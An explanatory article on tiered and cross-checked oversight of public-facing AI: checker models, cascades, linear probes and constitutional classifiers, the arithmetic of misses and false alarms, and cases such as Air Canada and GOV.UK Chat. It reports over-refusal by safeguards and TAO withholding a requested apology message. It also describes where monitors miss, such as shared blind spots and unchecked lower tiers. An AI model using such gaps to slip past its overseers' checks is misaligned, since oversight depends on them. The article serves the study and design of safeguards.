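# Tiered and cross-checked AI systems for public-facing AI

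## What tiered and cross-checked AI systems are

In a tiered or cross-checked AI system, other systems examine an AI's answers or actions before they take effect. The AI that answers the public, or acts for a user, is the first-line system. A checker, which can be a second AI model, a program that applies fixed rules, or a person, judges its output. Developers of AI products already combine several kinds of safeguard so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence in depth. These safeguards range from the training of a model to the monitoring of its use, and checks on single answers come between the two, just before an answer reaches a person.

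### The Air Canada case

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced bereavement rate. The chatbot there replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website, which had the opposite rule that the rate was not available for requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full fare, applied for the refund within a week, and spent the winter emailing the airline. An employee eventually conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay.

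In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, most of it damages. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

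A checker could have made the comparison that Air Canada expected of its customer, because the chatbot's wrong reply linked to the page with the correct rule. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the mistake may have come from a language model or a badly written script. The decision does not mention any review of the reply before Moffatt read it.

New York City had similar trouble with a chatbot it launched for business owners in 2023, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts. When reporters tested it in 2024, it gave advice that would have led businesses to break the law, for instance by taking a share of their employees' tips, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage. City staff then added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. This leaves users to check answers about rules they came to the chatbot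 to learn.

### Tiers, cross-checks and self-review

In a hypothetical example, a city runs an AI assistant that answers questions about benefits. A resident who receives a housing allowance has found a part-time job and asks how long they have to report it. The assistant answers 90 days, but the rule is 30.

Suppose the city puts a checker between the assistant and the resident. Approving a wrong deadline is a miss, and blocking or flagging a correct answer is a false alarm. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, 50 of them wrong, and the checker stops 40 of the wrong ones, the other 10 are misses. If the checker also stops 38 of the 950 correct answers, that is only 4% of them, but almost half of the 78 answers it stops are correct, because correct answers are so much more common. The city can usually make the checker stricter, which reduces misses but causes more false alarms, or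 more lenient, which does the reverse.

A tier is a level of checking that receives cases from the level below and can overrule it. The city might have a small, cheap model check every answer, pass the doubtful ones to a larger model, and pass any that the larger model cannot settle to a caseworker. Escalation means passing a case up because it looks risky, hard or disputed. The larger model's decision replaces the small model's, and the caseworker's decision replaces the larger model's.

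A cross-check compares two systems' outputs or has one system review the other's, and neither has to rank above the other. The city could put the resident's question to two models from different developers, and one might answer 30 days and the other 90. Since neither has authority over the other, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which answer to send. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a disagreement leads to no reply, a third opinion or a caseworker. Many designs combine tiers and cross-checks, with systems of equal rank checking each other at the bottom and a person who can overrule them at the top.

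Both differ from asking one model to reread its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and tested 14 open models that answer without a long reasoning stage. On average, the models recovered from the mistake 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to judge an action more leniently in the conversation in which they produced it than in a new one. Moving the review to a new conversation is an easy way to avoid that leniency, but it may not fix much else. When Tsui put mistakes that models had made unprompted into a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

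GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, falls between self-review and a separate checker. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a check on the user's question before the model writes an answer, a check on the answer, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to review. The technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes the check on the answer as another call to the language model. The software sends the model the answer and a set of numbered rules, and the model returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the answer breaks. This separates the check from the exchange that produced the answer. If the same model does both jobs, though, the check adds no knowledge of benefits or visas unless the software supplies it.

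A checker's rules matter as much as who does the checking. The full list of GOV.UK Chat's rules is private, but the examples in the documentation cover personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. An answer that gave the wrong deadline for reporting a job would not break any of those three rules.

An error is an unintended bad output, such as the 90 days in the benefits example. Manipulation is deliberate. Someone words a question to draw out a harmful answer or plants an instruction in material that the AI reads (prompt injection), and may also try to get past the checker. Both have happened with GOV.UK Chat. In two pilots with more than 26,000 questions, Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) counted 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reported that the safeguards stopped them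 all. The Government Digital Service puts the system's accuracy at 90%. The remaining 10% are often answers that deal with only part of the question, which a resident acting in good faith has no particular reason to suspect.

### The Etzionis' proposal

The idea of using AI to oversee AI predates the current chatbots. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed it together in 2016 and 2017. They are parent and child (UW CSE, 2016). *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) presented the idea to computer scientists, and *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) presented it to lawyers. The following summer, they called the structure "a tiered decision-making system" in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*,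 an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.

The lower level consists of operational systems, which do tasks such as driving a car or granting a loan. The upper level consists of oversight systems, which the Etzionis call AI Guardians, that keep the operational systems within limits people have set. The Etzionis took the pattern from ordinary institutions, where factory workers have supervisors, businesses have auditors and teachers have principals.

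*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* distinguishes five kinds of Guardian. An interrogator works out why something went wrong, such as whether a series of drone crashes was caused by sabotage, a flaw in the drone or a flaw in the AI that steers it. An auditor reviews decisions such as the treatment recommendations of intensive-care software, which a doctor may hesitate to contradict for fear of a lawsuit. A monitor in a driverless car prevents the car from learning to speed by imitating human drivers. An enforcer acts on repeated failures. If hackers keep breaking into a military contractor's computers, it warns the contractor, and if the warnings have no effect, it alerts the contractor's clients or suspends the contractor's clearance. An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from their past conduct and steers their devices and software accordingly, for example towards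 green investments.

For a public-facing assistant, the monitor is most like a checker because it can step in before any harm occurs. Interrogators and auditors mostly work afterwards. Their findings can lead to repairs or help a court, but they do little for a resident who has already missed a reporting deadline. An ethics bot, as the Etzionis describe it, supplies values to the operational system rather than judging its output.

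The Etzionis give three main reasons not to leave oversight to people. AI systems keep learning after launch, so they may drift from their programmers' guidelines without anyone noticing. They are opaque, because a company keeps the algorithm secret, the public lacks the training to follow it, or it is too large for even its programmers to understand. And they make many choices on their own. *Keeping AI Legal* illustrates the opacity with an imaginary bank that has told its software supplier not to use race, or stand-ins for race such as zip codes. The program still rejects Black applicants whose credit scores are as good as those of white applicants it accepts. A court needs to know whether someone arranged this or the program learned it from the data, and the Etzionis think no human expert could tell by reading the program. They add that a Guardian would need a tiny fraction of the time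 and money that a human reviewer would. The 2017 essay also argues that only a machine could react fast enough to halt a weapon when a child runs into the target area.

These reasons apply to the benefits assistant to different degrees. A caseworker with the rulebook can see that 90 days is wrong without understanding the inside of a language model. The greater difficulty is the number of answers to check. During GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, users asked 23,838 questions, and the Government Digital Service team reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, fewer than one in twenty. Reviewing a sample is a sensible way to measure quality, but it cannot protect people whose questions were not reviewed. The practical argument for automatic checkers in a service like this therefore rests mainly on speed and cost.

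The Etzionis did not want their Guardians to be rigid or all-powerful, since operational systems need latitude to learn. They also did not think a Guardian must be more intelligent than the system it oversees. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable and far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. People would keep the final say and an off switch for both levels, but the Etzionis went no further on the question of who guards the guardians.

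*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* addresses the objection that oversight systems might have the same faults as the systems below them. It answers that the two have different purposes, that unreliable Guardians would lose their reputation and their customers, and that a third layer could watch the second. The appeal to purpose is the weakest of these answers. An oversight program and a customer service program can both rely on the same outdated page about housing allowances, and then both will accept its figure of 90 days. A Guardian's reputation also takes time to form, and it forms only if somebody finds the errors the Guardian missed.

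Another complaint came from a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale, who argued in a letter to the same magazine (Issues' *Eyes on AI*) that the Etzionis gave the false impression that AI would need very little regulation. The scholar called for standards, testing and an enforcement regime. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because a regulator could require companies to install an AI Guardian. The magazine still considered the tiered proposal relevant in March 2023, and put it forward again in Issues' *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* when more than 1,000 executives and researchers asked for a halt in the development of advanced AI.

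### The argument for the design

The case for putting checkers between an AI and the public can be stated as an argument with four premises.

1. The checker often fails on different cases from the first-line system.
2. The checker sees enough to judge.
3. The checker's verdict changes what reaches the public.
4. The checker's false alarms and costs are bearable.

Therefore, less harm reaches the public.

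The conclusion is about safety relative to the same first-line system running unchecked, not perfect safety. The cases above partly illustrate what each premise requires, and the following sections test the premises against mathematics, experiments and deployed products.

A common picture of layered defence is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which a hole in one slice lies over solid cheese in the next. The International AI Safety Report uses a diagram of this kind, which Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces. Layering works only to the extent that the holes are in different places. In the benefits example the checker stopped 40 of the assistant's 50 wrong answers. If most of the 50 came from an outdated page that the checker also consulted, it might stop only 10, even though it would do just as well on a test of other mistakes.

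Air Canada's reply was polite and plausible, so a checker would have needed the airline's bereavement policy to catch the error. Even the right policy is sometimes not enough, because the correct answer may depend on the person asking. A checker that has only published guidance can test whether an answer agrees with it, but may be unable to detect that a resident has left out a second job. GOV.UK Chat does not connect people to an adviser who has access to their personal information, though some users in the pilots wanted one.

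New York's chatbot shows that identifying wrong answers can achieve little unless someone stops them from reaching users. Reporters found and published the chatbot's unlawful advice in 2024. The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take, but left the service running, and The Markup reported that readers still got wrong answers. The city took the chatbot down only around the start of February 2026, after a new mayor looked for savings. An automatic checker also achieves little if its warnings go into a log that nobody reads or arrive after the resident has closed the page.

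Holding an answer until the check is complete avoids that last problem, but people have to wait. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to respond. Government Digital Service attributes the slowness mainly to the more powerful models it now uses, and found that satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers. Showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest would shorten the wait, and users liked this in tests. But it would mean redesigning some of the safety checks, because a check on a finished answer cannot hold back a sentence that the user has already read. False alarms also cause problems. Of the 38 residents a day whose correct answers the city's checker blocks, some will phone the benefits office, and some may give up and miss the deadline that the assistant had got right.

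## Escalating answers through tiers

Escalation reduces the tradeoff between a strict checker and a lenient one, because a doubtful answer can go to a better-informed check before the system decides whether to block it. In the benefits assistant, the small model in the bottom tier could compare each answer with a summary of the rules. When the two seem to conflict, the larger model would read the resident's question, the answer and the full rules. Cases that depend on a point the rules leave open, such as whether two evenings of babysitting count as a job, would go to a caseworker.

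Computer scientists call such an arrangement a cascade. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) defines it as a series of stages, at each of which the system either accepts the current classifier's answer or defers to a more powerful classifier with more information. The final stage cannot defer. This requires planning in a public service, because the final stage may be a caseworker who is off duty. Someone has to decide whether the resident then waits, gets a phone number or gets the unchecked answer. The same paper contrasts the cascade with a flat router, which looks at a case once and sends it directly to one classifier. A router lets hard cases skip the lower tiers, but it has to identify them from the start.

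### What sends a case up

Low confidence is a natural reason to escalate a case. In the two-level design of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of safety checks for Google's models, a cheap first check scores each case. Scores between two thresholds count as doubtful, and those cases go to a language model that costs more to run, so widening the range raises the cost. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) escalates cases that score within a set margin of the line between safe and unsafe. A wider margin costs more and leaves fewer misses, but the gain can be small. Tripling the margin from 0.05 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed a combined score for misses and false alarms by only a few thousandths on four datasets. On a fifth, which covered toxic language, the line was at 0.15 rather than near 0.5, and the wider margin sent most of the samples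 to the slowest stage.

Escalating only when confidence is low misses cases where a checker is sure but wrong. A model given only an outdated page may be quite confident that the answer is 90 days. Disagreement can reveal the error if a second checker has the right page. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of medical AI agents that escalates cases on several grounds. A later version by Kim and colleagues made disagreement among the lower-tier agents one of the main grounds.

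When a system escalates cases by their stated risk, it sends up even those the checker is confident about. In tests by Kim and colleagues, agents were typically more confident when the system requested a human than when it did not, and most of their very confident verdicts were on cases the system rated as high or critical risk. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sophisticated judgement, but a simpler explanation is that the agents were instructed to escalate high-risk cases.

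A fixed rule escalates answers without relying on the checker's judgement. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes a research system that gathers information from patients but requires a licensed professional to approve any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient receives it. The city could similarly send caseworkers every answer that contains a deadline. That would catch the 90-day error regardless of the model's confidence, but caseworkers would also receive every correct deadline and might soon have more answers than they could read.

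### Misses and false alarms in two tiers

Suppose the city's assistant gives 100,000 answers, 2,000 of them bad. Tier 1 flags 90% of the bad answers (1,800) and 10% of the good ones (9,800), so most of the answers it flags are fine. Tier 2 checks these 11,600 answers and blocks 95% of the bad ones (1,710) and 2% of the good ones (196). The remaining 290 bad answers reach residents, 200 because tier 1 never flagged them and 90 because tier 2 cleared them.

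Under this arrangement, the system withholds an answer only if both tiers object to it. The city could instead let either tier block an answer, and tier 2 would then check every answer that tier 1 passed. The table compares both arrangements with using one tier alone.

| Arrangement | Bad answers stopped | Bad answers missed | Good answers blocked | Answers tier 2 examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
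| Tier 1 alone | 1,800 | 200 | 9,800 | 0 |
| Tier 2 alone | 1,900 | 100 | 1,960 | 100,000 |
| Both must object | 1,710 | 290 | 196 | 11,600 |
| Either can block | 1,990 | 10 | 11,564 | 88,400 |

The rates multiply. If both tiers must flag an answer to block it, the system blocks 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of bad answers and 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of good ones. If either tier can block an answer, only 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of bad answers get through, but the system blocks 1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8% of good ones. Compared with using either tier alone, requiring both to flag an answer reduces false alarms but misses more bad answers, and letting either block does the reverse.

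This assumes that the tiers err independently, so that tier 2 spots the bad answers tier 1 missed as reliably as it spots any others. The figure of 10 misses depends heavily on this, because checkers with a shared blind spot would miss more.

Switching from the "both" rule to the "either" rule stops 280 more bad answers but blocks 11,368 more good ones, or about 41 good answers for each extra bad one. That seems like a poor trade for questions about housing allowances, but it might be reasonable if a bad answer could help someone make a weapon. The "either" rule is also more expensive. If a tier 1 check costs a tenth as much as a tier 2 check, the "both" rule costs 0.1 + 0.116 = 0.216 tier 2 checks per answer, about a fifth of the cost of running tier 2 on everything. The "either" rule costs 0.1 + 0.884 = 0.984, almost as much as running tier 2 on everything.

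The weak point of escalation is that tier 2 never checks the answers tier 1 passes. Even a perfect tier 2 would leave 200 misses, while a tier 1 that flagged every bad answer would leave only 100 with the current tier 2. The city can reduce misses without buying a better tier 1 by setting the existing one to flag more answers. If it flagged 98% of the bad answers and 30% of the good ones, misses would fall from 290 to 138, but the number of good answers blocked would rise from 196 to 588. Tier 2 would also have to examine 31,360 answers, nearly three times as many as before.

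A caseworker could review the 1,906 answers that tier 2 blocks in the original example. At 1,000 answers a day, the caseworker would review about 19 a day, compared with 116 if tier 1 sent its flags directly to a person. A caseworker who judged every answer correctly would release the 196 good ones after some delay, though people do not always judge correctly. The 290 misses would remain because the caseworker would never see them.

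### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Tiered Agentic Oversight, or TAO, takes its structure from a hospital, where a nurse can call a physician and a physician can call a specialist. Its agents are general-purpose language models instructed to play these roles. One model, the recruiter, reads the case and lists the expertise required. Another, the router, assigns each expert to one of three tiers, with at most three agents in tier 1, two in tier 2 and one in tier 3. The team is then fixed, so the system cannot add another expert, such as a cardiologist, partway through the case.

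Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case for up to three turns. A case is proposed for escalation if any one agent recommends it or if the tier jointly decides to escalate. The tier above can refuse the case and return it with feedback. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the cases that tier 1 proposed, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from tier 2. Finally, a separate model reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the verdict. It is instructed to weigh the opinions by tier, confidence and quality of reasoning, so the specialist's opinion does not automatically decide the verdict.

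TAO therefore combines the two rules in the arithmetic above. Within a tier, any agent can propose escalation, which reduces the chance that a dangerous case stops too early. Between tiers, both sides have to agree, which saves the specialist's time but creates another point where a dangerous case can be missed. We can't tell from the acceptance rates alone whether the refused cases were harmless. In a later version of the paper, Kim and colleagues report the related and somewhat reassuring result that the hierarchy absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors and overruled correct agents in fewer than 8.4% of cases.

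In one of the paper's examples, a physician has prescribed the wrong medication to a patient with kidney failure and a pacemaker, and asks for a 50-word text message to apologise. TAO recruits a pharmacist, an internist and an expert in ethics or risk management. The first two rate the case as high risk, and the system's final rating is critical. TAO recommends investigating the error, reporting it to regulators and consulting a lawyer, which is defensible as a safety assessment but is not the message the physician asked for.

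Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods on five benchmarks. Five used a single model, with plain prompts, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, safety instructions or instructions to act as all three tiers. The other five used several agents that voted, debated, took on medical roles or divided up the search for harmful content. One of these systems adapts its team to the difficulty of the case. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. All scores except the first are percentages.

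| Benchmark | What it measures | Single model, plain prompt | Best other method | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to unethical or unsafe medical requests, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red Teaming | Appropriate responses to medical prompts meant to expose errors | 48.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| SafetyBench | Correct multiple-choice answers about physical and mental health | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
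| Medical Triage | Choices that match an assigned ethical attribute | 53.2 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful combinations of text and image resisted | 84.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

TAO came first on all five benchmarks in the results above, but on each one its margin of error overlaps with that of at least one other method. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it came first on four, and with OpenAI's o3 it came first on three and tied on a fourth. Most of its leads are small, and the largest was 8.2 percentage points, on Red Teaming with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The MedSafetyBench scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes a lower score as safer, but its tables mark the highest as best.

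The ablations, which test a system by removing or rearranging its parts, generally suggest that tier 1, the lowest tier, matters most. On MedSafetyBench, removing the tier 1 agents lowered the safety score most, followed by removing tier 2 and then tier 3. This makes sense because every case that starts in tier 1 depends on its agents. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because removing tier 1 takes away three agents and removing tier 3 takes away one. Putting all agents in a single tier also lowered the score, and a team made up only of tier 3 experts did worst.

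Kim and colleagues then varied which models worked in which tier. Putting the strongest model in tier 1 and weaker ones above it did almost as well as using the strongest everywhere, and the reverse order did worse. They conclude that stronger models belong low in the hierarchy. For a public service, this conflicts with the purpose of tiers, which is to avoid running an expensive model on every answer. If the city can instead get a cheap tier 1 to flag answers readily enough to catch nearly all the bad ones, it may not need a strong model there. In TAO, the tier 1 agents' assessments also feed into the final verdict, which may be part of why their quality matters so much.

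Because it runs more agents, TAO with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about six times as much per case as a single plain prompt and took 19.4 seconds on average instead of 3.6. TAO seems to make better use of additional agents than majority voting does. On the triage benchmark, its accuracy rose to 68.6% with six agents, while voting levelled off at about 62.8%. But the comparison favours TAO because, for each number of agents, it uses the best of several ways to divide them among TAO's tiers.

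In the clinician study, six doctors each worked through 20 triage scenarios, making their own decision before reviewing TAO's reasoning and recommendation. TAO chose correctly in 8 of the 20 scenarios (40%) on its own and in 12 (60%) after a doctor's feedback. The doctors' own average was 51.8%. Feedback corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, but eight answers stayed wrong. The improvement could be due to chance, because if feedback were as likely to make an answer wrong as to correct it, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

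The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed a human. They agreed poorly on whether the final recommendation was appropriate, and not at all on how confident they were in TAO's handling of the risks. In the triage benchmark, each scenario has a target attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion, and the correct action is the one that fits it. A doctor who chooses on other grounds can make a sound clinical decision that is scored as wrong, which may help explain why experienced people scored barely above half.

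None of these results come from live use. In the benchmarks, TAO responds to the prompts itself, so the results do not measure how many bad answers it would stop when checking someone else's. MedSafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench consist of requests that a model should resist, so a system that refused everything would do very well on both. A hospital's patients mostly ask ordinary questions, and the hospital would need to know how often TAO escalates or obstructs those to estimate its false alarms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks simplify clinical practice and call for studies of how TAO works with patient records and how it affects clinicians' workload, including whether staff start to ignore its alerts.

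### Tiered classifiers in deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have figures from live traffic, but for a narrower task. Anthropic's classifiers look for exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI has similar monitors for biology and cyberattacks.

Anthropic's first version, described in 2025, used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's reply. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on written rules about what the assistant may do, which allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the pair raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads the reply together with the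 request, because a reply that looks innocent on its own can be harmful in context. That classifier cost about 50% more to run than the original pair.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses tiers to reduce cost. A smaller model, which costs about a third as much to run as the second-stage model, checks every exchange and passes on roughly 10% of them. The first tier accounts for about 77% of the total cost, because it uses a third of a unit on every exchange while the second uses a full unit on only one in ten. The whole redesign cut costs by a factor of 5.4, but an updated second-stage classifier would have cut them threefold without any tiers, so the rest of the redesign contributed a factor of about 1.8.

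To reduce computation further, Anthropic needed a first tier that added almost none, so it used the assistant's own activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it writes. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to produce a score. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate model of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

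In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange while the assistant is still writing. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic compares this to passing a request to a manager, but the final score combines both tiers, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier. A very high probe score can therefore outweigh a lower classifier score.

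Cunningham and colleagues ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The table compares it with its predecessors, with the compute used by the original pair of classifiers set to 100.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
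| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Out of 100,000 queries, the probe escalated about 5,500, and the system refused about 50. If the probe had refused queries by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused roughly 110 times as many. Escalation allows the first tier to be wrong about most of the queries it flags, as long as a flag leads only to another check. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

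How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. The 0.05% rate is 87% below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 and about a third below the 0.073% in the table, though the two-model design had an even lower rate. Switching from that design to the probe greatly reduced computing but slightly increased refusals. The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, and some of those 50 refusals may have been justified, so false alarms could be rarer still. Misses are much harder to count, because nobody has labelled the other 99,950 exchanges.

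The benefits assistant would have difficulty matching such a low rate. Very few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, and the subject is recognisable from the wording. But a wrong reporting deadline looks like a right one, so the city's first tier would probably have to flag a larger share of answers to catch most of the errors.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first tier is a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of an attempt to get around the assistant's rules. Filtering by subject is easier and doesn't require guessing at intentions, but it escalates every biology student's homework, so the second tier's workload depends on how popular the subject is. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the filter in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, covers cybersecurity as well as biology, and flagged content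 goes to a second model that reasons about whether it is safe.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model of this type that reads a written policy and works out whether content breaks it. OpenAI's technical report warns that the model can be slow and need a lot of computing, which is a good reason to keep most traffic away from it. The report's results also suggest that a larger model is not always better in a second tier. On one moderation test, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions both scored 82.9%, while the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking scored 79.8%. On another test, GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than both. OpenAI also notes that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning model.

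Two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read their activations. According to NeuralTrust, when these detect a possible problem, the assistant stops displaying its reply while a separate check decides whether to continue. This is one way to handle the problem GOV.UK Chat had with showing words before the check was complete. Most users see the reply as the model writes it, and only those whose exchange is flagged have to wait. Those users may already have read a few sentences, which matters less for a long set of laboratory instructions than for a one-line answer about a deadline.

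OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The blocked activity can include false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for people with legitimate work to do. It has tried to reduce the harm from false alarms in two ways. Since GPT-5, it has trained models to give a safe, general answer to some questions they might once have refused outright. When the GPT-5.6 safeguards block a request, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex let the user retry it on a less capable model, so a security engineer with a harmless question can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

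## Review by a second model or a panel

In a tiered system, the higher tier settles doubtful cases. When the checker is a model of roughly equal rank, the developer has to decide how its review affects the answer and how much of the review the user sees. One option is for one model to draft an answer and another to revise it. The user then gets a single answer and usually can't tell what the reviewer changed. Another is for several models to answer separately, which shows the user where they differ but leaves the user to decide which to believe. A third is for a panel to vote on each draft, and the first-line system writes a new one whenever a draft fails. The user again gets one answer, perhaps after a delay, and can infer only that enough checkers approved it.

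### One model drafts and another reviews

Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report with citations. In March 2026, Microsoft added a review step called Critique, announced in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). One model plans the research, finds sources and writes a draft, and a second model reviews and improves it. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers the whole request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation. Microsoft wants the reviewer to strengthen the report without becoming a second author.

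The user receives only the finished report, so they can't tell whether the reviewer removed a serious error or just tidied the headings.

Microsoft tested Critique on a benchmark from *DRACO* (2026), a paper by researchers at Perplexity and in academia. The benchmark's 100 tasks cover 10 areas, including law, medicine and finance. They are based on requests to Perplexity's research product, chosen partly because the users had seemed unhappy with a response. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task, around half of them about factual accuracy, and a language model judges whether a report meets each one. The criteria are weighted, with the heaviest penalties for dangerous medical advice.

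The best system in the paper, Perplexity's research product running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 50.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points more, or about 57.4%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. These scores depend heavily on the judge. The same Perplexity system got 70.5% from Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, although all three judges ranked the top systems in the same order. OpenRouter, which sells a product that combines several models, also warns that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists later results of up to 86.4% for Anthropic's models, but Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, so these results don't show whether a newer model working alone would beat Critique.

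The 7-point lead also doesn't measure the effect of the review, because Researcher and Perplexity's product differ in their models, search tools and instructions. *DRACO* cautions that scores for whole products are hard to attribute to their parts. In its own results, with GPT-5.2 as the grader, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.7% with ordinary search and coding tools, 7.7 points less than it scored inside Perplexity's system. That difference came from the software around a single model, and it is slightly larger than Critique's entire lead.

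Microsoft's comparison of Researcher with and without Critique is more informative. Adding Critique raised scores by 3.33 for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, and it also improved citations. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, though each of the three score increases is less than half the lead over Perplexity. Scores rose significantly in 8 of the 10 areas, but not for academic questions or "needle in a haystack" tasks, which involve information that is hard to find.

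The review helped somewhat more with coverage and presentation than with accuracy. But the post by gauravanand doesn't report what would have happened if GPT had reviewed its own draft in a new session, or if Researcher had spent the extra computation on a longer search. The benefit might come from using a second model or simply from having the draft reviewed.

### A second model or a second look?

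In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It had to submit a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests then determined which programs worked.

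| Model that wrote the draft | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT's drafts improved by 12.9 percentage points when GPT reviewed them and by 18.1 when Claude did, so most of the benefit came from review itself rather than from using a different model. Reviewing Claude's drafts was useless or harmful. GPT fixed 3 of Claude's failed programs but broke 13 that had worked.

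This is worse than an ordinary false alarm, because a reviewer that can rewrite may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read by hand, helpful reviews tended to fix one flaw and keep the draft's structure, while harmful ones tended to discard a sound approach and start again. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes anything, which seems sensible. GPT also had little room to improve the results and many chances to make them worse, because Claude had already solved 106 of the 116 problems.

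In this test, using Claude alone was better value than having it review GPT's drafts. Claude alone solved 91.4% of problems at about $0.23 per problem, while a GPT draft with a Claude review solved 89.7% at about $0.44. The pair is still useful to someone who already depends on GPT for drafts.

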